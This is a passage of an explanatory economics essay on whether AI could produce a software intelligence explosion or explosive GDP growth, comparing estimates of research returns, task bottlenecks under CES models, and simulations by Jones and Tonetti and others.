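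The model's blow-up date, when it reaches infinity, is close to those 17 months but distinct from them. If the doublings kept shrinking at the same rate, infinitely many would fit into 19 months. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, also give a blow-up date of 16.65 months, which they get by treating 4.5 months as a measure of the initial speed. The first doubling then takes only 3.9 months, because progress accelerates during it. Li and colleagues warn that neither date is a forecast.

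The equation probably stops applying well before either date. Ord points out that output can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for each trip around the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. Li and colleagues show that with any fixed delay, an r above one still makes growth eventually exceed any constant rate, but A remains finite at every date (the Type I explosion of Aghion, Jones and Jones). The largest training runs now take three months or more, and the third doubling in the table takes less than that. To keep to the table's schedule, AI researchers would soon have to find most of their gains without training a new model from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving an existing model as one way to do this, but say it is unclear how far such methods can go.

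The equation also has trouble with the jump in research effort at the start of the calculation. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches expert researchers, OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them, with a range of 2 to 200 million. Leading companies now employ thousands. The 17-month example leaves out this jump and starts at today's pace. With a λ of 1.40, a thousandfold jump in research effort would make progress about 16,000 times faster overnight, and efficiency would double every 12 minutes.

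The standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even when there are already millions of them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that research takes time however many people do it, because experiments have to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. According to the article, automating research would still probably lead to a technological explosion, though these constraints could delay it.

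### What the estimates of r rest on

The values 1.40 and 1.01 are averages of estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, for three areas of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They used the number of papers published in each area to measure research effort, and compared its growth with existing estimates of how fast the software had improved. If software efficiency quadruples when cumulative research effort doubles, r is two.

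The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would be enough for an explosion in all three areas. But the uncertainty is large. The 90 percent interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, while the intervals for the other two areas reach down to 0.73 and 0.38.

Paper counts are also a crude measure because they miss work that never becomes a paper and assign each paper to one area even if its ideas are useful in another. Language models, for instance, depend on a technique called residual connections that draws heavily on computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill had only average rates of software improvement to measure the results of this research, so they assumed that software had progressed at a constant pace.

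An average λ of 1.40 should raise some doubt, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. The ratio of the exponents is probably more reliable than either exponent. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between the exponents. If λ were one and r still 1.39, the blow-up date in the example would move from 19 months to about 26.

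As a check, Ho and Whitfill looked at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled. They guessed that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the research input. Using continuous growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of these multiples, r comes out as

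1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is so close to one that it is inconclusive. Computing power is a larger problem for the 17-month example. AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to run on, and a software explosion is supposed to happen with a roughly fixed number of chips. If labour contributes only a third of the research input and the chips for experiments don't increase, the relevant ratio is a third of r. An r of 1.39 becomes 0.46, and Ho and Whitfill's other estimates also fall below one.

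It is unclear whether chips limit research this tightly. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can learn something about large models from small experiments, and that AI may get better at this. But past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and some of the gains credited to better software may depend on that growth. If so, the measured r is too high for a period when the number of chips is fixed. The estimate also omits some things that would raise it, such as improvements made to models after their main training run. Finally, existing estimates use the efficiency of training, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of operating a finished model. This difference could make the estimates too high or too low.

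A newer estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates progress in capability, which lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, from progress in efficiency, which lets it do more work per chip on the tasks it can already do. Both must be fast enough, because people have to do any tasks AI can't, and a fixed number of chips can do only so much work at a given efficiency. The return for capability is 3.45, well above one. For efficiency it is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. The growth rate of efficiency affects the result more than all the other inputs together, and existing estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

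These calculations concern what would happen if current trends continued or AI took over research completely. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' scores on many tests. In their model, progress accelerates on its own if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate from the speed-ups AI engineers report that the actual gain has been around 9 percent since coding agents arrived, though it seems to be rising. They call their calculation rough, but it gives little support to the idea that a software explosion has begun.

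### From software to the whole economy

Even if r were clearly above one in software, we could infer little about GDP from that, because r appears to be much lower for other kinds of technology. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that research effort had to rise steeply to keep progress at a constant rate, in fields as different as agriculture and semiconductors. Their findings imply an r of about 0.3 for the economy as a whole.

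With a λ of one, this corresponds to a β of about 3.3. If an AI research workforce grew in step with the general level of technology, each doubling of technology would double the workforce but make new ideas about ten times harder to find. Growth would therefore fall by four fifths. In the software example, by contrast, a doubling raises the pace of progress by 31 percent.

A software explosion, in which AI software improves faster and faster, is therefore different from a GDP explosion, in which the economy's yearly output, including food, housing and medical care, grows faster and faster. A software explosion could still greatly affect the rest of the economy by supplying it with researchers. On a steady path, the level of technology is proportional to research effort raised to the power r. If r is 0.3, a hundredfold increase in effort would eventually make technology about four times better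 than it would otherwise have been. This is a level effect, but it is far larger than any task-based estimate of AI's effect on productivity.

It also assumes that AI can replace researchers in every field. But chemists have to wait for reactions, and drug companies have to spend years on trials with patients. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that, because of such delays, even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could improve rapidly at the narrow job of making AI more efficient without getting much better at the tasks most firms pay for.

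### Machines that build machines

The other route to a takeoff doesn't need any new ideas. An economy saves part of its output and invests it in capital, while some existing capital wears out. The capital stock grows at the rate

growth = saving rate × (output / capital) − depreciation rate

If an economy saves 22 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital to depreciation each year, and has $3.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, its capital grows by 0.22 / 3.5 − 0.05, or about 1.3 percent a year.

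In an ordinary economy, investment alone can't keep growth going. Someone has to operate the machines, so a tenth truck is of little use to a firm with nine drivers. As capital piles up, each additional dollar adds less output. In this example, growth stops when capital reaches 4.4 times yearly output, because all saving then goes into replacing what wears out.

If AI and robots can do every job, including building and running more AI and robots, this limit disappears. Firms can add a truck together with its driver. Twice as much capital produces twice as much output, and the capital-output ratio stays where it is. The growth rate then depends heavily on what that ratio happens to be:

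| Capital per dollar of yearly output | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| $4.40 | 0% |
| $3.50 | 1.3% |
| $2.00 | 6% |
| $1.00 | 17% |
| $0.63 | 30% |

A ratio of one means that a machine produces output worth its own price within a year. At 17 percent growth, the economy would double in about four and a half years, even with no new inventions after machines took over the work.

Growth depends heavily on the assumed rates of depreciation and saving. Machines that replace people might go out of date faster than today's mix of factories and houses. With depreciation of 20 percent instead of 5, a ratio of one would give growth of only 2 percent. Households might also save more or less than they do now. As long as the ratio stays constant, so does the growth rate. Replacing labour in production can therefore raise growth permanently to an explosive rate, but does not by itself make growth accelerate.

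### How the two feedbacks combine

Growth accelerates again, in another Type I explosion, once the machines also improve. Aghion, Jones and Jones consider an economy in which capital does all the work and output equals technology times capital. Better technology lowers the capital-output ratio, so each dollar invested produces more. Suppose the ratio starts at one and technology improves by 2 percent a year. Output at first grows about 19 percent a year, the 17 percent from investment plus the 2 percent from technology, and the growth rate passes 30 percent after about 20 years.

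They get a Type II explosion, with infinite output at a finite date, when machines also do the research. In this case people can even keep part of the work in production. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output pays for more machines, and those machines do more research. Write α for capital's share of production, which is about 0.3 today. Better technology by 1 percent then eventually leads to 1 / (1 − α) percent more capital. If the number of machine researchers grows with the capital stock but each one remains as good as before, a simple version of their condition for an explosion is

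r / (1 − α) > 1

If each machine researcher also becomes more productive as technology improves, as in a software explosion, the condition is easier to meet:

r × (1 + 1 / (1 − α)) > 1

The table gives the left-hand side of each condition when r is 0.3, the value for the whole economy. Output explodes if the left-hand side is above one.

| Machine researchers | Capital's share 0.3 | Capital's share 0.5 | Capital's share 0.7 |
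|---|---|---|---|
| More of them, but no better | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| More of them, and better | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.30 |

With capital's share at its present level, automating research is not enough to produce an explosion in either case. The same research produces one when machines do most of production. As capital's share, α, approaches one, any r above zero is enough, however quickly ideas get harder to find.

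In their review of the literature, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically across a wide range of models, whereas automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone. In these models, robots that can build a factory are at least as important as AI that designs better AI, although public discussion tends to concentrate on the latter.

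Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about research because they divide it into sectors, where a discovery in one can make research in another more productive. Higher output also finances more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no single sector would pass that threshold on its own.

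In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The result is striking because it requires so little automation outside software. But it depends on how fast AI software is improving and how long the trend can last, both of which are uncertain. In their model, tasks that people still do slow the process but don't prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

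Improvement could come from data as well as research. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which firms produce data, such as recordings of customer calls, as a by-product of their ordinary work. They use it to train AI, which then takes over more tasks and makes machines better at those they already do. With a fixed capital stock, the last human tasks disappear only slowly. When firms can also reinvest their output in machines, growth explodes within a finite time, even if data has steeply diminishing returns. Wages still stagnate in the long run. Farboodi and colleagues prove that the explosion occurs under their assumptions, but they don't show that it would happen soon.

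### The population singularity of 2026

The equation behind the software explosion has also been used to explain human history. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that, for most of the past, more people meant more inventors, and better technology fed more people. As Ord recounts, Kremer found that growth sped up substantially over the last million years and was roughly proportional to population size. If people live near subsistence, better technology soon leads to a larger population, so research effort rises with technology, just as it does when AI systems do the research.

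If population's growth rate is proportional to its size, population follows von Foerster's hyperbola, which reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues noted about a month before that date that world population was still finite.

The curve stopped fitting the data once richer people began to have fewer children, because better technology then no longer brought a proportional increase in the number of possible inventors. No one could have predicted this from two thousand years of population estimates, because the old relationship had held for nearly all of that time.

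AI could restore the relationship, since a company can copy an AI researcher in moments if it has a chip to run it on. This is a good reason not to treat two centuries of steady growth as a law. But the evidence for an r above one covers far fewer years than von Foerster's did, and comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. The forecasts based on it, whether 17 months or six years, depend on research effort continuing to rise in step with technology, which would stop if some essential part of the work still needed people.

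## Growth models in which the tasks left to people hold growth down

As machines get better at some tasks, total output depends more and more on the others. In several growth models that include this effect, AI speeds up growth much more slowly than in the models of a software explosion. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to this effect.

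### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece as it did in Beethoven's time. But factory workers produce far more per hour than they used to, and their wages have risen accordingly. Musicians' wages have to rise too, or few people would become musicians, so concerts get more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects teaching, nursing and haircuts.

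Baumol's cost disease slows growth by shifting spending away from the products that become cheaper. Suppose a country spends half its income on factory goods and half on personal services, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If goods become 100 times cheaper relative to services, people buy ten times as many of them relative to services. Spending on goods falls to a tenth of spending on services, so its share of total spending drops from 50 percent to about 9. If factories get 10 percent more productive every year, this adds 5 percentage points to annual growth when goods are half of spending, but only about 0.9 points when they are 9 percent.

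*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that something similar has happened to computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of income in US private business has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent.

### What happens when some tasks become free

Economists usually model this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. If y is the amount done of each task and σ (sigma) is the elasticity between tasks, output is

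Y = [average of y^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below one, the exponent inside the average is negative, so a task done in huge quantities contributes almost nothing to the average, and the scarce tasks determine the result.

Suppose that people do every task, and labour is the only input. Then machines make a share s of the tasks free and unlimited. Those tasks drop out of the average, and the people who did them move to the remaining ones, which each get 1/(1−s) times as much labour as before. Output rises by the factor

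(1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

With an elasticity of 0.5, this is 1/(1−s) squared.

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.42 | infinite |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 10 | infinite |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | about 2,150 | infinite |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 4.6 million | infinite |

In the earlier example, where the elasticity was one half, free paperwork could at most double the insurer's output. Here the same elasticity gives a fourfold gain because the clerks also become site inspectors. With an elasticity of zero, the whole gain comes from people changing jobs. With an elasticity of one, making even one minor task free makes output infinite, which is one reason Jones and Tonetti consider a value below one natural.

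For any elasticity below one, partial automation raises output by a finite amount, and most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first 90 percent of tasks multiplies output by 100, and automating the next 9 percent multiplies it by 100 again. If AI took over one percentage point of all tasks every year, output would grow by 2 percent in the first year, 4 percent in the 51st and 23 percent in the 91st, and it would quadruple in the 99th.

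In Aghion, Jones and Jones's model of AI, tasks that are essential but hard to improve can keep growth limited even when machines do nearly everything else. Growth can still explode if AI automates both production and research, as it can in Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025).

The tasks left to people also hold back research. Tadepalli applies the same formula to AI research with an elasticity of 0.61. If AI could do half of the research tasks, even unlimited computing power would raise research output only about sixfold. If it could do 90 percent, the limit would be about 370-fold.

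The gains are smaller if displaced workers do nothing else. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI did all the work software does now, with infinite productivity, while the output of every other task stayed the same. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so GDP would rise by about 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. If AI also did all office and other mental work with infinite productivity, which they put at a third of GDP, the gain would be just under a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent, the result the formula gives with an elasticity of 0.2.

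These figures probably understate the gain from automating mental work. If all the displaced office workers could do physical work as productively as the people already doing it, GDP would rise by about 48 percent in the example that uses a third of GDP. Retraining would take time, and many of them would never become as productive, so the real gain should lie between the earlier figure and 48 percent.

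### Weak links in American economic history

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, asks why US growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years even though some technologies have improved enormously. He argues that the tasks left to people hold growth down. For example, people still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

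In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to a machine when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first. The gain comes later because the machine keeps improving at the task, while a person hardly does.

Jones and Tonetti estimated how much work machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. Across US private business, machines' share of tasks rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti combined this with official productivity data and estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

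They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. TFP growth since then would have been at least 87 percent lower. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that almost no income went to them, and making them even cheaper would have added almost nothing to growth.

Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT "heroic", and the results are sensitive to it. If machines took over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The lost growth also depends on the elasticity, rising from 57 percent at an elasticity of 0.1 to 134 percent at 0.5, which means TFP would have fallen. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes a version from the month before, attributes only "around half" of past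 growth to automation.

### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so it has the same weak links. They set the elasticity to 0.3 and the returns ratio r to a third, which is close to the estimate of 0.3 for the whole economy.

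In one version, AI continues the past pattern of automation, and in the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI continues the past | The whole economy is like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | income becomes infinite before 2060 |
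| If people must always do 3 percent of tasks | growth eventually falls to a low rate | growth eventually falls to a low rate |

In the version where AI continues past patterns, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be on the old trend. The fast version starts in 2020 with growth at twice its usual rate, which did not happen, so its dates are a better guide to how long a growth explosion takes than to when it would occur.

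The numbers are also preliminary. Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk show growth reaching 13 percent in the fast version, and Bayesian Investor's critical blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), dates this to 2040. Jones sums up the simulations by saying that growth could indeed explode, but slowly.

The slow version is closer to an explosion than its growth rates suggest. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback between automation and research with a number that works like r: growth eventually explodes if it is above one. They approximate it as

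(people's yearly improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / output growth

For the slow version, the approximation gives (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3, or about 0.98. The exact value is 0.95. At that value, growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year, but it takes well over a century to get near that rate. For the computer version, the value is about two. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the approximation gives 1.3 for the slow version, so even a continuation of the past would end in an explosion.

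### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas also expect bottlenecks to limit growth, although they think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. They accept that a textbook growth model can easily produce explosive growth if capital replaces labour. But they argue that growth above 10 percent within the next 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely, because five assumptions would all have to hold:

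1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce. The assumption fails if people also want goods that still need messy human work, a personal relationship or scarce physical inputs.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

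They suggest growth of 4 to 5 percent a year as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. That rate is 2 to 3 points above the US trend and higher than most economists who expect a modest boost would predict.

In the CES example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and ordinary growth of 2 percent, AI would have to make about 17 percent of tasks free over 15 years to raise growth to 4.5 percent, and about 43 percent to raise it to 10 percent. With an elasticity of 0.3, the figures are about 23 and 55 percent.

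The five conditions are not independent, so listing them separately can make the outcome look less likely than it is. For example, AI that could do most research could probably do many other jobs as well, and firms would have good reason to invest in it. If each condition had a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would therefore be higher than the 17 percent implied by treating them as independent.

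Not all five assumptions are strictly necessary. In the earlier example where machines do every job, growth would reach 10 percent once capital was worth about one and a half times yearly output. That ratio is much lower than today's, and reaching it would take better or cheaper machines, but after that growth would not need explosive technological progress. A cyberattack that destroyed 5 percent of output would lower growth for a year, but attacks would have to get steadily more destructive to hold growth down for a decade. The first two assumptions matter most, and both depend on which tasks people would still do.

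### Which bottlenecks would last

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for at least several decades, including caring for confused dementia patients at night, rewiring renovated buildings, teaching kindergarten and playing professional sports.

Rewiring a building is hard for machines because it takes dexterity in unfamiliar places, and a good enough robot would remove that obstacle. Professional sport is different because spectators pay to watch people, so a robot that runs faster than a sprinter would not replace the sprinter, just as motorcycles have not. Kindergarten teaching and nursing have some of both problems, since the work is partly physical and partly being a person whom a child or patient trusts.

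Bayesian Investor expects robots to outperform people at all the tasks that growth requires by about 2030, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The post rightly points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. Its prediction about robots is less well supported, because it assumes that AI's rapid progress on computer tasks will carry over to physical ones and cites only two papers on robot dexterity. Jones gives self-driving cars as a counterexample, since they are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 driverless car race.

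If robots did replace human labour, other things would limit growth. Bayesian Investor mentions energy, and Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources, and the slow pace of organisational and political change. Energy is an easier limit to relax than labour because robots could build power stations, but they could not make more land. The elasticity would still matter without human workers because it determines how much a shortage of land or minerals holds back the rest of the economy.

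Even a permanent bottleneck leaves a lot of room for growth. Suppose that people must always do 5 percent of tasks and all the others become free. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output eventually reaches 72 times its starting level, which would take 45 years at 10 percent annual growth. The case for slow growth in the coming decades therefore depends much more on machines taking over tasks slowly than on a few tasks always needing people.

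Firms also try to automate weak links. When a task is scarce, the people who do it earn more, and firms gain more from automating it. Farboodi and colleagues find a similar effect in their model of data-driven automation. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, firms have to keep doing the ones machines are bad at, and so collect the data needed to automate them. When capital is fixed, the last tasks are automated slowly because firms get more out of using their machines elsewhere, even though the machines could do these tasks.

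### How well economists know the elasticity

Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti base their estimate of 0.3 on a review of studies of a related quantity, the elasticity between capital and labour. They argue that the capital-labour elasticity is an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also replace labour with capital by automating more tasks. However, two recent studies they cite put the upper limit higher, at 0.4 to 0.5 and at 0.5 to 0.7.

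According to Bayesian Investor, a later draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2. At that value, the gain from making 90 percent of tasks free is 18-fold. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for AI research, it is about 370-fold.

The falling income share of computers is good evidence that the elasticity is below one, but it cannot show how far below. Computers' share rose in the late 1990s, presumably because firms were giving them new tasks faster than the old tasks were getting cheaper. The CES formula also assumes that the elasticity stays the same whether machines do half of all tasks or 99 percent of them, and no existing data can test that assumption.

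### How fast automation would have to be

According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), Davidson and colleagues respond to the bottleneck argument by saying that a singularity remains possible if machines take over tasks fast enough.

The CES example shows roughly what "fast enough" means. Suppose machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year and do them at almost no cost. With an elasticity of 0.3, output grows as follows.

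| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Output growth |
|---|---|
| 1.7% (US private business since 1950) | 2.5% |
| 4.2% (the US computer industry, 1987–2017) | 6.3% |
| 6.5% | 10% |
| 17% | 30% |

At the pace of the past 75 years, people's share of tasks halves about every 40 years. For explosive growth of 30 percent a year, it would have to keep halving about every four years. Outside software, Davidson and colleagues' model needs less automation than this. In the simpler CES economy, AI might keep up such a pace for a while by taking over work that people do at a computer. To sustain it after that, firms would have to build enormous numbers of robots that could do most physical work.

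## Why the outcomes may look all-or-nothing, and what lies between

Models of growth under AI can produce many futures near the old trend, many far above it, and few in between. Forecasters usually expect a central outcome, with other results less likely the further they lie from it. The models can produce a different pattern because they contain thresholds, near which a small difference in one parameter eventually leads to a very different path.

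### Two thresholds

The first threshold is a returns ratio, r, of one. Fully automated AI research accelerates if r is above one and fades if r is below one. Cunningham and colleagues call r exactly equal to one a "knife-edge".

The second threshold is the point at which machines do nearly everything, so that the tasks left to people no longer limit output.

Together, the thresholds allow four kinds of future:

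| | People still do essential work | Machines do nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| Research does not accelerate | Modest boost, or somewhat more | Fast but steady growth |
| Research accelerates | AI improves rapidly, output much less so | Takeoff |

The all-or-nothing argument assumes that the modest boost and the takeoff are much more likely than the two mixed cases. There is some reason to think so, because AI that could do all research could probably do most other jobs too, and automating production makes research more likely to accelerate.

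Li and colleagues provide figures that show how empty the middle can be in the case of AI software. They start from an estimate of r with a 90 percent interval from 0.73 to 2.09, and spread the probability in a single hump. In 74 percent of cases, r is above one. In most of those, the model soon reaches infinity, and in only 7.4 percent of them does it take more than ten years. After ten years, therefore:

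- in 69 percent of all cases, the model has already reached infinity
- in 26 percent, progress is slowing down
- in 5 percent, progress is speeding up but the model has not yet reached infinity

The percentages show how ordinary uncertainty about one parameter can lead to two separate groups of outcomes. They are not a forecast, because Li and colleagues chose this distribution only as an illustration and their model leaves out shortages of chips and data.

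### Two almost identical values of r

Let e be the return to research effort minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find (λ − β), which is above zero when r is above one. If software efficiency starts out growing at the rate g₀, its growth rate after t years is

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − e × g₀ × t)

Suppose efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at first, which makes g₀ about 1.85 a year. The table shows how long a doubling would take at the pace reached in each year.

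| Years since the start | e = +0.05 | e = 0 | e = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 1 | 4.1 months | 4.5 months | 4.9 months |
| 5 | 2.4 months | 4.5 months | 6.6 months |
| 10 | 0.3 months | 4.5 months | 8.7 months |

These figures describe software, not GDP. If β is about one, the outer columns correspond to an r of 1.05 and 0.95. The two columns are hard to tell apart after a year, but the first reaches infinity in year 11, while growth in the second keeps slowing.

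No current estimate of r is precise enough to distinguish these two values. On a steady path, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates in which all software improvements together raise efficiency from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. Replacing the lowest estimate with the highest multiplies r by about 1.8, which would raise it from 0.75 to 1.38, for example.

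### Why an average misleads

Suppose a forecaster sees a 90 percent chance that the economy will grow 2.2 percent a year, and a 10 percent chance that it will grow 15 percent a year. The average is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 15 ≈ 3.5 percent

Neither future delivers growth of 3.5 percent. Someone who hears only the average might plan for an economy that the forecaster considers practically impossible.

The result also depends on what the forecaster averages, even if the forecaster's opinion stays the same. After ten years, the economy would be 1.24 times its original size in the slow future and 4.05 times in the fast one. The probability-weighted average is 1.52 times, which corresponds to growth of 4.3 percent a year. The same calculation over 30 years gives 7.3 percent, because the fast future accounts for a growing share of the average.

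Averaging the views of different people has the same problem if they fall into two camps. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to yearly growth over a decade. It advises governments not to average the extremes, because the two mistakes cause different harms. A government that borrows against a boom that never comes risks a debt crisis, while one that plans for modest growth may be unprepared for mass unemployment. The article recommends tracking evidence such as wages by occupation and how long research takes to lead to a patent. However, its chart replaces each published range with the median, which hides how uncertain the individual forecasts are.

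### Slow accelerations and growing chip supplies

Some futures lie between a modest boost and a takeoff. In the simplest case, r is just above one, and the model reaches an infinite value only in the distant future. But with the starting pace used above, this takes more than ten years only if r is between 1 and about 1.05. A forecaster would need a strong reason to expect a value in such a narrow range.

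There is more room for a middle below the threshold. The rule that progress fades when r is below one assumes a fixed number of chips, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If companies use the additional chips to run more AI researchers, the growth rate of efficiency settles at

r / (1 − r) × growth rate of chips

With an r of 0.6, efficiency would double about every 4.6 months, close to the starting pace in the table. Progress would neither fade nor explode, and this would not require r to have one exact value.

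This could continue for several years but hardly for ten, because ten years at that rate would multiply the number of chips by more than 150,000. Cunningham and colleagues expect that shortages of power and capital could slow the growth in computing much sooner. The formula also assumes that chips contribute to research only by running AI researchers, although experiments need chips too.

### What a deployment delay changes

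An improvement to AI speeds up research only after a company has trained and deployed the improved system. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay D to the equation for software progress:

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (k × A(t−D))^λ

Here A is software efficiency, and c and k are constants. The AI researchers working today are as efficient as the software was D months ago, but the difficulty of finding the next idea depends on today's software.

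With any fixed delay, growth still accelerates if r is above one, but A stays finite at every date. During a period as long as the delay, the researchers can be only as good as the software that existed when the period began, so they can make only finite progress.

With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the total number of efficiency doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If efficiency has been doubling every 4.5 months when AI takes over the research, progress in this equation becomes ten times as fast after about three years. Without the delay, that would take less than a year and a half.

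A delay of a few months therefore rules out a mathematical singularity but postpones a software explosion by less than two years. Over ten years, this does little to weaken the all-or-nothing picture. Longer delays matter more. With a three-year delay, the number of doublings would take more than six years to double. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software partly because better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction that take years.

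### Limits that turn an explosion into a burst

Ord describes how an explosion might unfold. Progress first speeds up as AI shortens the time between rounds of improvement. When that time cannot get any shorter, progress continues at a fast but steady rate, then levels off as AI approaches some ceiling.

Some of the ceilings Ord lists are too remote to matter within ten years, such as having only one star to draw on while civilisation is confined to the solar system. Others could be much closer, such as the best performance neural networks can achieve with a given amount of computing power, or a lack of training data in fields where people rarely write down what they know.

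Parts of the software can also reach limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency, which can improve only twofold. Bottlenecks can limit gains too. If AI can improve only one of two necessary processes, and each uses half of the computing resources, overall efficiency can at most double. The researchers expect such limits to produce temporary "growth spurts" in AI progress.

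The distance to the ceiling matters most when r is just above one. In the example with an e of +0.05, software would have to become more than 10²² times as efficient by year ten. After a thousandfold improvement, which would take about three years, progress would be only 1.4 times as fast as at the start. If software could not improve much beyond that, progress would accelerate little.

A ceiling also makes a deployment delay matter more. With an r of 1.39 and no delay, a thousandfold improvement speeds up progress by a factor of about 15. With the three-month delay, the factor is only about 3.5, because the researchers always lag behind the software they are trying to improve.

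Nobody knows where the ceiling on software improvement is. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, by a factor of 700 since its release. A thousandfold improvement from today would be only slightly more than that. If the ceiling is close to a thousandfold, a software explosion could end within a few years, after a large but finite gain. If it is a billionfold, limits on software probably would not prevent a takeoff within ten years.

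### Automation that arrives task by task

Gradual automation is the strongest reason to expect growth over ten years to fall between a modest boost and a takeoff. The second threshold separates these outcomes sharply only if the last human tasks disappear quickly. In the previous section's example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, output growth rises smoothly with the rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks. If they take over 3 percent of those tasks a year, output grows about 4.5 percent a year, within the 4 to 5 percent range that Moll and Imas suggest as a baseline. If they take over 10 percent a year, output grows about 16 percent. A wide range of automation rates therefore produces intermediate growth, whereas a slow software explosion requires a very specific value of r.

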